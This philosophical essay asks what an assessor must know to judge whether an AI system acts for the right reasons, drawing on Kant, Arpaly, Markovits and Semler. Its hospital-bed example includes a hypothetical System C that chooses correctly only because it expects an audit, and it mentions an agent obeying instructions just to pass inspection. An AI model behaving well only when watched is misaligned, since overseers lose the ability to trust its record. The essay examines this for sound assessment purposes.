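# What must be known about an AI system to judge whether it acts for the right reasons

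## What does it mean to act for the right reasons?

In moral philosophy, acting for the right reasons means doing the right thing because of what makes it right. Someone who does a good deed only for personal gain doesn't deserve the credit due to someone who does it for the right reasons. This distinction now matters for AI systems too, because they screen job applicants, advise patients and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A system can do the right thing on the wrong basis. It may rely on a detail that usually accompanies what matters morally, or behave well only because it predicts that it will be checked. To identify such cases, an assessor needs information about how the system reached its decision. What information is needed depends on what it means to act for the right reasons, a question philosophers long studied with only humans in mind.

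The standard example is a shopkeeper in Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), who charges everyone a fair price, including children and newcomers, because a reputation for honesty is good for trade. Kant does not deny that the shopkeeper does the right thing, but most people feel that he earns no particular moral credit for it. Philosophers use the term *moral worth* for the credit an agent earns for a right action because of why he did it. Arpaly, in *Moral Worth* (2002), attributes the shopkeeper's lack of moral worth to his reasons. He acted for profit, which is not what makes fair pricing right. The facts that do make it right, such as the customer's trust that he won't cheat, are its *right-making features*, and they did not motivate him.

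### Normative, motivating and explanatory reasons

The word "reason" has several meanings here. A *normative reason* is "a consideration that counts in favour of" an action, whether or not anyone acts on it. The phrase is T. M. Scanlon's, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) adopts it. A *motivating reason* is the consideration for which someone in fact acted. Many writers have used "explanatory reason" as another name for a motivating reason, but *How many kinds of reasons?* (Alvarez, 2009) argues that explaining an action is different from motivating it.

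Sarah buys a new mobile phone because she thinks a thief has taken her old one. If a thief has taken it, the theft is a *normative reason* for her to buy a phone, and it would be one even if she had not noticed the loss. It is also her *motivating reason*, since it is the consideration she acted on. Now suppose the old phone is in a coat pocket. There was no theft, so she does not have that normative reason, but she still acted in the light of a supposed theft. Alvarez would call this only an apparent reason. Other philosophers count false considerations as motivating reasons, and that looser usage is more convenient here. The fact that Sarah believed her phone had been stolen explains the purchase, so it is an *explanatory reason*. It did not figure in her thinking, which was about the phone and not about her own beliefs.

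An explanatory reason need not be anything the agent considered. Fred gives to charity because he is generous, but he doesn't see his own generosity as a reason to give. Angie missed a party because she forgot about it, and she had no motivating reason for staying away. Events that involve no agent have explanatory reasons too, as when Alvarez's tulips died because of a cold spring. Every output of a machine has an explanatory reason in this sense. Whether a machine can also have motivating reasons is disputed, but the term *decision basis*, meaning the features, weights and aims that produced a system's output, can be used without settling that dispute.

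### From duty to right-making features

On Kant's account, the shopkeeper lacks the motive of duty. An action has moral worth only if the agent does it for the sake of the moral law. Any other motive may lead to the right act on one occasion and the wrong act on the next, and Kant calls agreement with the law from such motives "only very contingent and precarious" (quoted in Tal and Tierney, 2023, *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*).

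Markovits (2010) argues in *Acting for the Right Reasons* that an action has moral worth if and only if the agent's motivating reasons coincide with the normative reasons that morally justify the action. These reasons are the facts that make the action right, rather than its rightness itself. Someone who pulls a stranger out of a river because the stranger would otherwise drown meets the condition, even without any thought of duty.

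Someone's reason for acting can coincide with the reason that makes the act right and still serve a further aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia retells a case of Markovits's in which a man runs into a burning house where a child is trapped. His reason is that he can help the child escape, which is also the reason that makes running in right. But he wants to help only because he expects a reward, so he does not respond to the child's life as something that matters. Markovits's fuller statement deals with this by comparing only noninstrumental motivations, what the agent wants for its own sake, with noninstrumental justifications. It also lets moral worth come in degrees, according to how far the two overlap. Judging whether someone acted for the right reasons therefore requires knowing both which consideration they acted on and whether it served some further aim.

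Anyone who applies Markovits's condition needs a view from ethical theory about which features make actions right, because the condition does not settle this. She argues that her account has implausible results when combined with utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most welfare, and she counts this against utilitarianism.

Arpaly had defended a similar position eight years earlier, and her best-known case is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn. Huck travels down the river with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck shares his society's belief that helping Jim is theft from Jim's owner. He looks for an excuse not to turn Jim in, finds none and resolves to do it, but when the chance comes he cannot. He blames his own weakness. On Arpaly's reading, the time with Jim has led Huck to see him as a person like himself, although Huck has never explicitly concluded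 this, and Jim's personhood stops Huck from turning him in. If so, Huck acts for a right-making feature and deserves praise, even though he doesn't know that his reason is a good one or that he is acting on it.

Arpaly grants that whether Huck deserves praise depends on how one reconstructs his motives. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett took Huck to be merely soft-hearted. If only a reflex stopped him, like the one that makes people favour animals with big eyes, Arpaly would give him no credit. On both readings, Huck does the same thing and gives the same account of himself.

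### Caring about rightness, or about what makes acts right

These cases reflect a disagreement about what a good agent cares about. Kant, and more recently Paulina Sliwa and Zoë Johnson King, think moral worth comes from wanting to do whatever is right and acting because the act is right. Markovits and Arpaly think it comes from caring about the things that make acts right, such as another person's pain or freedom. Philosophers usually call the first kind of concern *de dicto* (for morality under that name) and the second *de re* (for the things morality is in fact about).

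Arpaly's *Moral Worth: You Can't Have it Both Ways* offers a test for distinguishing people who care about morality de dicto from those who care about it de re. Diana cares about it de dicto, Deirdre de re, and both always act well. Then a clever teacher convinces them that morality requires something they had until now rightly refused to do. Diana starts doing it. Deirdre still refuses, and says that if this is wrong, she does not want to be right. Before this, their conduct had not revealed the difference between them.

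The strongest consideration on Diana's side is luck. Tal and Tierney describe a professor who gives her students generous extensions during a pandemic. If she does so to get good evaluations, she does right by accident. She might instead give them because she cares about the students' well-being, while mistakenly believing that she must never break the university rules against extensions. Defenders of the rightness view call this an accident too, because concern for well-being does not aim at right action and will sometimes lead away from it. In Barbara Herman's example, a helpful person lends a hand to someone struggling with a heavy painting, and that someone happens to be an art thief.

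Wanting to do right is not enough. In another of Arpaly's cases, Ron, an extremist, believes that killing is wrong only when the victim is a fellow Jew. He would like to kill Tamara but refrains because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. His principle would still permit him to kill anyone who is not Jewish. Sliwa (2016) requires both concern for doing what is right and knowledge that the action is right. Ron's belief that he must not kill Tamara is true, but it rests on a false principle and hardly amounts to knowledge.

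Huck's case supports Deirdre's side, since many people want to praise him and the rightness view seems bound to call him lucky. Michael Smith, whom Tal and Tierney quote, also supports her side. He argues that good people care directly about honesty, justice and the welfare of their children and friends, and that someone who cared about these only as ways of doing what is right would strike most of us as having a fetish rather than a virtue. Markovits denies that luck is involved, because if an agent acts on the very facts that make an action right, it is no coincidence that the action is right.

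Cunningham, in *Moral Worth and Knowing How to Respond to Reasons*, objects that the right-making-features view gives credit to agents who make serious moral mistakes. An example Arpaly gives of her own conduct also shows that an agent can be moved by a right-making feature and still do the right thing by luck. She cheered up a sad student by telling him that somebody liked his work. This was true, and she was right to say it, but she would have said it even if it were false, which would have been paternalistic and wrong. She was moved by the student's well-being, a real right-making feature, but she acted rightly only because what she said happened to be true.

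Her answer is to give partial credit. Suppose that rightness depends on well-being, respect for people's autonomy and fairness together. An agent who responded to only one of these did better than the shopkeeper, but her act lacks full moral worth. The thief's helper has the same defect, since his concern is good but leaves out the owner of the painting. The answer seems sound, but it makes full credit harder to earn. Besides being moved by a good consideration, the agent must have been influenced, in about the right proportions, by the considerations that could have counted against the act. If the act happened to satisfy those considerations, it doesn't show whether they influenced the agent.

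Some philosophers would give credit for both kinds of concern. Tal and Tierney argue for this view from wrong acts, where both kinds of motive seem to affect how much discredit the agent deserves. Under a dualist proposal on the Blog of the APA (2025), people deserve praise for what they care about and for what they try to do about it. Arpaly thinks the compromise is impossible. She argues that a motive good enough to earn credit for right acts should also excuse the agent when it leads by honest error to a wrong one. If wanting to do right is such a motive, it excuses the sincere Nazi. But honest error about facts can remove credit as well as blame. Eve escapes blame if she gives Sasha poison believing it is vitamins, and she earns no credit if she gives him vitamins believing they are poison. If moral error works the same way, Huck earns no credit, because he believes he is doing wrong.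 So one can give credit for the bare will to do right or give credit to Huck, but not both. The parallel between factual and moral error is the step most open to challenge. Arpaly defends it by arguing that, without it, it is unclear what people mean when they say that moral ignorance excuses.

### Right, creditable, reliable

Three judgments are easily confused: that the act was right, that the agent deserves credit for it, and that one can rely on the agent next time. Philosophers have long agreed that the first two differ. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, held that the motive makes no difference to the morality of the act but a great difference to how we judge the agent. In Arpaly's example, two people do the same good by giving the same sum to Oxfam, but one gives from compassion and the other on her accountant's advice.

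Credit and reliability are harder to separate, because the shopkeeper's profit motive is also a poor guide to honesty. Arpaly imagines a world in which an invisible hand makes it a perfect guide. The shopkeeper would then never cheat anyone, but he would earn no more credit than before. She compares him to someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal and so happens to read a superior novel. A long record of good conduct is not enough to earn credit either. Steve, a teacher, has not missed a class in twenty-six years. His record reflects well on him if it comes from devotion to his students, but not much if it comes from a blind work ethic that would have made him just as punctual as the manager of children in an unsafe fireworks factory.

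A person can also deserve credit for acting for the right reasons without doing so reliably. Arpaly's fair-weather philanthropist gives for good moral reasons as long as she isn't preoccupied with serious troubles of her own. She deserves some praise for each gift, even though a charity shouldn't count on her to give again.

Yet the worth of an act is not fully separate from what the agent would have done in other circumstances. In *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*, Isserow (2019) starts from two plausible ideas: a praiseworthy act is never right by accident, and how someone would have acted in other circumstances does not determine the worth of what she actually did. These ideas conflict because "not by accident" seems to mean that the agent would still have done the right thing had circumstances been somewhat different. Isserow concludes that neither Kantians nor their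 rivals can keep both ideas without redefining "accident".

The question of whether an agent deserves credit may not apply to an AI system, but it is often urgent to know whether the system will keep acting well. That also depends on its reasons. A shopkeeper who charges fair prices only to keep his customers will do so only as long as cheating would drive them away, and nobody can tell this from his prices alone.

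### Terms for AI systems

A *trained model* is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called its parameters. An automatic procedure adjusts these over many examples until the program produces the wanted outputs, so nobody writes its rules by hand. A charity might use such a model to decide which families receive emergency money. A *feature* is any property of the input on which the output can depend, such as a family's income, its postcode or the length of its letter. (Researchers who study the inside of models also use the word for an internal pattern that represents such a property.) Few features of an application are right-making; what makes a grant right is the family's need. A *proxy* is a feature that accompanies a morally relevant one and can stand in for it, as postcode can for need. A model that relies on postcode will mostly choose the right families,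 but it will make more mistakes if poor families move to other areas.

*Explainability* is the degree to which people can get an account of why a system produced an output. *Interpretability*, the study of a trained model's internal workings, is one way to get such an account. If the model can write, another way is to ask it. *Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches the process that produced the output. If the charity's model turns a family down because of its postcode, but the refusal letter gives the family's income as the reason, the explanation is unfaithful, even if the income was too high.

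## How does knowing a system's reasons differ from knowing that it can act for reasons at all?

Knowing that someone can act for moral reasons is different from knowing that he did. Kant's shopkeeper can act for moral reasons, since he can see that a child trusts him not to cheat her and he understands why cheating her would be wrong. He could charge her a fair price for her sake, but he does it because it is good for business.

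Whether a decision-maker can act for reasons at all (the *capacity question*) differs from why it made a particular decision, or what its decision basis was (the *content question*). People rarely separate the two when they judge one another, because they take the capacity of other adults for granted. With a machine, neither answer is obvious. Someone could prove that a chatbot is a genuine agent and still not know why it recommended a particular drug. They could also explain the recommendation fully without proving that the chatbot is an agent.

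### Two questions, four cases

On a crowded train, a woman gives up her seat to a man on crutches. None of the other passengers doubts that she can act for reasons, but they can't tell whether she felt sorry for him, wanted to impress her companion or was about to get off anyway.

A lender might score applicants with a simple formula that adds 40 points for every year without a missed payment and subtracts 25 for every outstanding loan, and approve anyone who scores at least 200. An applicant with six good years and one loan scores 215 and is approved. With five good years, she would have scored 175 and been turned down. Anyone who can do the arithmetic knows the complete basis of the decision, yet the formula has no more reasons than kitchen scales do. The people who chose the weights had reasons, but those reasons are theirs, and we can't learn them from the formula.

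| | We know the basis of the decision | We do not know the basis of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| **It can act for reasons** | An old friend who lends you money because you can't pay the rent | The woman on the train |
| **It cannot act for reasons** | The lender's points formula | A trained model that scores loans using millions of parameters |

Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, are hard to place in the table. Philosophers disagree about whether they can act for reasons at all, and even their developers only partly know what their decisions are based on.

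The two questions call for different evidence. Judging whether a system can act for reasons at all requires a theory of what acting for a reason involves, and then evidence of what the system does in many different situations and perhaps of what goes on inside it. A single decision is very little evidence of this general capacity. Identifying the system's reasons for a particular decision requires evidence about that decision, such as which facts the system had available and whether a different fact would have changed the result.

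Jen Semler's doctoral thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025) illustrates how hard it can be to judge whether a system can act for reasons at all. An extraterrestrial called TJ lands on Earth, speaks English and interacts with people, but scientists cannot yet work out how TJ functions. Before TJ may move freely in society, a group of philosophers has to decide whether TJ is a moral agent. Intuition is a poor guide, and the philosophers also have to decide how much TJ's insides matter, such as whether their verdict would change if TJ's brain turned out to consist of gummy worms or of tiny people in a control room. But even if they were confident that TJ is a moral agent, they still would not know TJ's reasons for a particular act, such as carrying a neighbour's shopping home.

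Some evidence bears on both questions, which makes them easy to confuse. If correcting the number of loans an applicant has turns a refusal into an approval, the decision depended on that number. People who act for reasons also change their decisions when the relevant facts change, but so does a points formula, which has no reasons. Showing that a decision depends on a feature therefore helps to identify a system's reasons, if it has any, but isn't enough to show that it can act for reasons at all.

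### What it takes to act for moral reasons

*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) defines a moral agent as a genuine source of moral action, which roughly means something that can act from moral reasons and bear moral responsibility for what it does. According to the paper, a moral agent needs four capacities: action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding.

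Action here means intentional action. On the standard philosophical theory, an event is an intentional action only if mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. A toddler's reach for a biscuit meets this condition, but the points formula's output does not, because the formula has no mental states.

Toddlers are not moral agents, because they lack moral concepts such as wrongness. For Semler, having a concept roughly means being able to use it accurately and appropriately, which may take more than producing the right word in the right place. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute. Someone with moral concepts should also be able to tell a moral rule, such as not hitting people, from a mere convention, such as not wearing pyjamas to school.

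Responsiveness to moral reasons involves three abilities. Suppose Aleks can take a short way home that would injure a bystander, or a longer way that would injure nobody. He must notice the bystander, count the injury as a reason against the short way, and be able to let that reason guide his choice. A person can have some of these abilities and lack others, as when somebody knows that pain counts against an action but is bad at recognising pain in a face. Being able to let reasons guide him also means that Aleks would have chosen differently if the reasons had been different, for instance if nobody had been standing on the short way.

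A moral agent also needs moral understanding. Someone could give each reason the weight that a moral rulebook prescribes and act accordingly, with no idea why. Semler uses a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills to describe what this person lacks. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation of it, explain it in her own words and reach the right conclusion about a similar case.

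Something can act for reasons without acting for moral ones, as the toddler does with the biscuit. The capacity question therefore has a weaker version, whether a system can act for any reason at all, and a stronger version, whether it can act for moral reasons. Anyone who wants to credit a system with acting for the right reasons has to answer the stronger version.

### Does acting for reasons require consciousness?

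Many philosophers think that nothing can be a moral agent without *phenomenal consciousness*, the felt side of experience, such as how pain feels. Semler distinguishes this from *access consciousness*. A mental state is access conscious if its content is available to memory, reasoning and other mental systems. She agrees that a moral agent needs access consciousness but denies that it needs to feel anything.

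She checks whether any of the four capacities requires feeling. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country, so she brings her passport to Zurich, but holding this belief doesn't feel like anything. Thea wants a marker so that she can write on the whiteboard. On the most popular account, this is a desire because of how it combines with her beliefs to produce action. If beliefs and desires don't require feeling, then acting on them doesn't either. A machine that believed helping a stranger was right, and wanted to do what was right, would act for a moral reason when it helped.

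That machine would resemble Arpaly's Diana, who cares about morality under that name. The argument doesn't depend on this, because Semler also thinks a machine without consciousness could simply want other people to be well off, which is closer to what Deirdre cares about.

Moral concepts such as pain are harder, since nothing without feelings can know what pain feels like. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno makes a similar point about wrongness. He compares someone without moral emotions to a blind person who carries a device that identifies colours. She can draw most of the conclusions about red that sighted people draw, but she misses the connections between colours and moods, which depend on how colours look. Semler replies that it is too strict to deny that the blind person has the concept of red, and that she can still learn that blue makes people calm. Likewise, a machine could know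 that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad and how pain affects what people do. Semler thinks this is enough to know what one owes people in pain. People understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though they cannot imagine what its suffering is like.

Carissa Véliz, who co-supervised Semler's thesis, disagrees. In *Moral zombies* (2021), to which Semler replies at several points, she argues that algorithms are not moral agents. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that functions exactly like a human but has no experiences. Véliz thinks that moral agents have to "feel the pull" of moral reasons. When people consider doing something, they imagine the pleasure or pain it might cause, and this moves them. To do this, they need some sense of what pleasure and pain are, though they need not have gone through every kind of suffering. On her view, algorithms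 have no such sense, so they neither respond to reasons nor have autonomy.

Semler answers that feeling is how humans usually come to act on moral reasons, but not necessarily the only way. If we learned that a woman had made a series of sensible moral decisions uninfluenced by feelings, we would not conclude that she was unresponsive to reasons. Feelings can also make it harder to act well, especially when one's own interests are at stake. Suppose the zombie harms someone, knows that this was wrong, can explain why, and offers compensation. Semler sees no clear reason why its ignorance of what harm feels like should stop us from holding it responsible.

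The zombie example doesn't settle this dispute. A zombie does everything a human does by definition, but someone who thinks that feeling is part of responding to a reason will say that it only appears to respond. Semler's human examples are more persuasive, but they make a better case for responsiveness than for understanding. People can grasp the moral importance of being a refugee without having been one, but they have suffered in other ways. Semler admits that nothing that now exists has moral understanding without consciousness, and that her claim is to some extent speculative. She thinks she has at least shifted the burden of proof to those who insist on consciousness, who must explain what a feeling adds that knowledge about feelings cannot supply.

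The dispute over whether a system can have reasons at all matters less when the question is what those reasons are. If two zombie shopkeepers charged fair prices, one for the sake of trade and the other because customers trusted it, only the first would start cheating when cheating became profitable. Even if neither has reasons, their decisions have different bases, and an assessor would want to know the basis for each shopkeeper's decisions.

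### Soldiers who lack the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, deny that machines can act for reasons. They write about autonomous weapons, which would choose and attack targets without further human intervention. Critics often object that such weapons would make mistakes, which better engineering might fix. Purves and colleagues found two objections that no improvement in the technology could answer.

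One objection is that machines cannot exercise moral judgment. A robot follows step-by-step instructions, so programmers would have to write moral judgment down as a complete set of rules. John McDowell and other philosophers have argued that this is impossible, because mechanically applying any such code, however subtle, will seem wrong in some cases. *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, replied that programmers don't have to write the rules. A machine can infer its own principles from a large set of sample cases, and a computer emulation of a human brain would not need written principles either. This reply has grown stronger since 2015, because trained models now do much that nobody knew how to write down as rules. A computer running such a model still follows instructions, but they specify arithmetic rather than moral principles. This removes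 one argument that no machine could have moral judgment, though it doesn't prove that a trained model has it.

The other objection would apply even to a weapon that never chose a wrong target. Scanlon holds that taking something as a reason is basically having a belief-like attitude that it counts as one. Mark Schroeder holds that you have to find the consideration salient in a certain way when you think about the action. Purves and colleagues claim that a machine can't have either attitude. In Markovits's terms, they object that such a weapon can't perform an act that has moral worth.

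Purves and colleagues imagine two soldiers who fight in a just war. The racist soldier hates the enemy's ethnic group and welcomes the chance to kill its members. The sociopathic soldier has no such hatred. In the passage Dombrovszki (2021) quotes in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, he may have joined the army because he loves following orders, and he doesn't treat harm to others as a reason against an act. Both soldiers attack only legitimate targets and use no more force than the rules of war allow. Many people would still be uneasy about sending either of them to fight, and Purves and colleagues think anyone uneasy about the sociopath should be equally uneasy about an autonomous weapon. Real armies contain some sociopaths, but foreseeing that a few will enlist is different from adopting a policy of deploying them in large numbers.

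The racist soldier is as able to act for moral reasons as the shopkeeper is, but he acts for a terrible reason, so his problem is one of content. Purves and colleagues assume that the sociopath can't act for moral reasons in any situation, which makes his problem one of capacity, though they acknowledge that the psychology is controversial. Some evidence suggests that psychopaths recognise moral facts but are unmoved by them. Semler thinks that psychopaths may be moral agents, though bad ones, in which case the sociopath's problem would also be one of content. The sociopath is also an imperfect model for the weapon, because he does act for reasons, such as his love of following orders, whereas the weapon is supposed to have none.

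Some critics accept that weapons lack reasons but dispute what follows. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) argues that a weapon incapable of acting for the wrong reason may be morally preferable to an ordinary soldier, who will probably act for the right reasons but may not. Dombrovszki objects that the argument against the weapons also threatens driverless cars, which most people welcome, because they too sometimes have to make life-and-death decisions. Purves and colleagues themselves do not call for an absolute ban. They think other considerations could outweigh their objection, for example if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

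Functionalists would challenge the claim that machines can't act for reasons. They hold that a state is a mental state if it has the right causal relations to perceptions, behaviour and other mental states. The belief that it is raining, for instance, is a state that rain typically causes and that, together with a desire to stay dry, makes people take umbrellas. If this is right, a machine with suitably organised inner states would have beliefs, including beliefs about reasons. It could believe that the presence of civilians counts against firing. Functionalism doesn't make feeling a condition of belief, and Semler points out that its main rivals don't either.

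Purves and colleagues meant their claims to hold for all future AI "into perpetuity", but the weapons they had in mind were narrow systems that couldn't play a good game of chess, diagnose an illness or pass for human in conversation. Such a weapon plausibly has no attitudes about reasons, but it is much less plausible that no machine ever could. If functionalism is true, machines could have reasons, but that doesn't settle whether any existing machine has the right organisation.

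### Do current AI systems have the capacity?

Semler thinks that AI systems could in principle be moral agents, but that none were when she submitted her thesis in January 2025. This is consistent with her article, which is about what a machine without consciousness could be. The thesis focuses on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error to obtain more of a reward.

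Her first argument is that these systems can't act intentionally because they lack mental states on either of two views of the mind. Interpretivists hold that something has beliefs and desires if ascribing them makes sense of its pattern of behaviour. Representationalists hold that it needs inner states that represent the world. Semler argues separately that the systems have only a minimal level of the moral competence that moral agency requires, because they aren't responsive to moral reasons and lack moral understanding. A simple program such as the points formula meets none of these requirements, but there is more room for disagreement about language models.

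The AI agents of 2026 are mostly language models trained further by reinforcement learning and connected to software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves. They combine the two kinds of system that Semler considered, but her conclusion may not apply to them unchanged. Her argument still has force where it rests on how developers train these systems, because the basic methods are similar, but any part that rests on what the systems could do by early 2025 has to be argued again.

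On the interpretivist view, the case against AI systems acting for reasons has become harder to defend. When an agent works towards a goal for hours, notices that a step has failed and tries another route, it is natural to explain its behaviour by ascribing aims and beliefs to it. On the representationalist view, long tasks prove less, because acting for reasons depends on having the right inner states. Testing Semler's conclusion would therefore require evidence about the agent's internals rather than a list of its accomplishments.

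Success at long tasks also doesn't show that an agent has the moral capacities. An agent may become much better at finishing its work without becoming better at noticing whom the work harms, or at treating that harm as a reason to stop. Only tests of moral competence can show whether it has improved at these. Both the weaker and stronger versions of the capacity question are therefore still open for the agents of 2026.

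### Acts that are wrong and agents who are responsible

There may also be more than one kind of moral agency. If a gust of wind destroys Marvin's house, he has had bad luck, but if an adult named Tommy destroys it, Tommy may have done wrong, and Marvin may hold him responsible. Semler argues that judging an action wrong and holding someone responsible for it depend on different kinds of agency. *Deontic* moral agents, named after the Greek for duty, are those whose actions can be morally wrong. *Responsible* moral agents are those who can appropriately be held responsible, and only they are moral agents in the full sense.

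Something could then do wrong without being responsible for it. A hiring program that was a deontic agent but not a responsible one would wrong an applicant if it rejected her because of her accent, but it would make no sense to blame the program. If the people who built and used it had also taken every reasonable care, there might be nobody to blame. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*, and Semler thinks her distinction helps to identify the genuine ones. She thinks existing AI systems are far from being moral agents of either kind.

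Moral worth requires responsibility, since only someone who can deserve blame for a wrong act can deserve credit for a right one. An AI system might therefore be close enough to an agent for its acts to be wrong, but still be unable to deserve credit for its right acts.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* takes a more practical view of blame. Military robots that have to tell friend from foe will sometimes get it wrong, and they might learn from their mistakes more easily if they could interpret human expressions of blame and respond to them properly. But even if blaming a robot works, that doesn't show that it deserves the blame, just as shouting at a dog may stop it from chewing the furniture without making the dog guilty.

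### If the system has no reasons

Suppose the answer to the capacity question is no for the charity's model and every other AI system in use. An assessor could still answer the content question, because doing so doesn't require the model to believe or want anything. If the model chooses families by their postcode, it relies on a proxy, whether or not it is an agent. The assessor can compare the features it uses with the features that make a grant right, much as Markovits compares a person's motivating reasons with the normative ones. She can also predict where the model will go wrong and advise the charity to replace it.

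She can also ask about a system's aims, in a sense that doesn't require it to want anything. A chess program may give up a bishop to win the queen, and this explains the move well even if the program doesn't really want the queen. Similarly, an AI agent might follow its instructions only because doing so helps it pass an inspection, like the man who ran into a burning house for a reward. The points formula doesn't plan, so it makes no sense to ask whether it favours punctual borrowers for their own sake or as a means to something else.

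If the model did not act for reasons, nobody could praise it for a good decision or blame it for a bad one. People could still praise or blame the staff who built it, but the staff's reasons may differ from the basis of the model's decisions. The staff may have cared deeply about families in need and unknowingly trained a model that relies on postcodes. They would deserve some credit for their concern, but it would not make postcodes a better basis for the model's decisions.

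The assessor would also lose some grounds for expecting good decisions in new situations. A caseworker who gives money to low-income families because she understands what poverty does to people will probably help a well-paid family that has just lost everything in a flood. She knows why income matters, so she can see when it stops being a good guide to need. A model may give income the right weight in ordinary cases without this understanding, so the assessor would have to check separately whether it would help the flooded family.

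The model also could not answer for its decision. If a family objects, the caseworker can admit that she overlooked something, reconsider and apologise. The model may produce a different decision when someone enters new facts, and a language model may produce the words of an apology, but if it has no reasons, the charity's staff will have to answer for the decision. Semler argues that delegating moral decisions to such systems is wrong even if their outputs are reliable and accurate, because it replaces what should be a moral action with mere behaviour.

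## What must an assessor know about a decision to judge the reasons behind it?

A record of a system's decisions does not show why the system made them, because systems can make the same decisions for very different reasons. A hypothetical example illustrates what else an assessor must know.

### Three systems and one bed

A hospital has one intensive-care bed left and two patients who could use it. This happens 1,000 times over a year, each time with a different pair of patients, and exactly one patient in each pair came by ambulance. Assume for now that the right choice is always to give the bed to the patient in greater medical need.

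System A picks the patient in greater need in order to get that patient treated. System B picks the patient who came by ambulance. Very sick people tend to call ambulances, so in 940 pairs this is also the needier patient. System C picks the patient in greater need only because it expects an auditor to check its choices. If it expected no audit, it would skip comparing the patients to save work and pick the first name on the randomly ordered list.

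A and B agree in 940 of the 1,000 pairs, and an assessor who saw only those pairs could not tell A from B. In the other 60, the less needy patient came by ambulance, and B gives that patient the bed. An assessor who checked 20 of the 1,000 pairs at random would have a 29 per cent chance of seeing none of these 60 and so missing the difference.

C makes the same choice as A in all 1,000 pairs. Changing the medical facts wouldn't distinguish them either, because as long as C expects an audit, its choices depend on those facts exactly as A's do. If the two patients swapped conditions, for example, A and C would both switch to the other patient. To tell A and C apart, the assessor has to change whether C expects an audit.

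| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choices in 1,000 pairs | 1,000 | 940 | 1,000 |
| The patients swap medical conditions | Switches | Doesn't switch | Switches |
| The patients swap means of arrival | Doesn't switch | Switches | Doesn't switch |
| The system learns that there will be no audit | Still goes by need | Still goes by ambulance | Picks the first name on the list |

### Six things to find out

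To judge the reasons behind a decision, an assessor needs to know:

1. what the system took the facts to be;
2. which features changed its output, in which direction and with what weight;
3. whether those features are right-making or proxies;
4. what aim the decision served;
5. which opposing considerations the system registered;
6. how far the pattern holds in other cases.

If she lacks any one of these, she can reach a wrong verdict.

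Suppose a laboratory mixes up two blood samples, and A gives the bed to the less needy patient. An assessor who knew only the patients' true conditions would conclude that A doesn't follow need, although it did follow need according to the information it had. Sarah made the same kind of mistake when she bought a new phone. False or unreliable information can also lead to a right choice. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone leaves on time for an appointment after glancing at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. A would be lucky in the same way if a broken monitor gave every patient in one bay an alarming reading and the needier patient happened to be there.

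The assessor may also want to know what the decision-maker should have known. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) describe a doctor who gives a drug to a patient with a heart condition, believing it is safe. The drug came with a warning about such patients, but the doctor was too lazy to read it, and the patient died. They would judge the doctor's blame by the risk he would have seen if he had read the warning.

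Knowing what information a system had does not tell an assessor what it used. A and B receive the same records, which contain both the test results and the means of arrival. The philosopher Donald Davidson made this point about people, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates it with Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber for a haircut. Larry might also have wanted a cream soda and known that Gus sold it. Either desire would make sense of the visit, but he went only for the haircut. An assessor who assumed that B used the test results just because it had them would credit B with a reason it merely could have had.

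The assessor also needs to know whether each factor counts for or against a choice, and how much weight it has. If she knew only that oxygen levels affected a system's choices, she might approve of a system that counted a low level against giving a patient the hospital bed. And if a system gave ten points for arriving by ambulance and at most one for medical need, need would affect the scores but rarely change who got the bed.

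Changing one feature at a time can hide which features mattered. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a man who plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella, and who wants both of them dead. He would still plant it if it affected only one of them, so neither death, taken separately, seems to be his reason. Similarly, suppose a system gives priority to anyone whose oxygen or blood pressure is critically low. If a patient has both problems, changing only one reading to normal doesn't affect the patient's priority, so the assessor has to change both to see that they mattered.

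Even if the assessor has established that B's choices depend on arrival by ambulance and are nearly always right, she would be wrong to think that arriving by ambulance makes them right. Testing B more thoroughly cannot correct this mistake, because which features make a choice right is a moral question. A also detects need only indirectly, through oxygen levels, blood pressure and so on, but it can use these readings as evidence of need. It does so if it disregards a reading that has stopped indicating need, for example because the sensor has slipped off the patient's finger. B, by contrast, picks the ambulance patient even if his record states that he called an ambulance only because he can't drive.

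The assessor could know all of this about C and still be wrong. C reads the records correctly, relies on the medical facts and gives them the right weight, and those facts do make its choices right. Unless she knew C's aim, she would judge it no differently from A. C has the same defect as the man who ran into the burning house for a reward.

An aim can guide a decision without appearing in the reasoning about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes how Captain Sullenberger landed an airliner that had lost all thrust, without loss of life. He said afterwards that he had not been thinking about the lives at stake, and suggested that doing so would have distracted him. It would be perverse to conclude that he did not care whether his passengers lived. Likewise, A could compare two sets of readings without referring to anyone's survival and still be doing so for the patients' sake.

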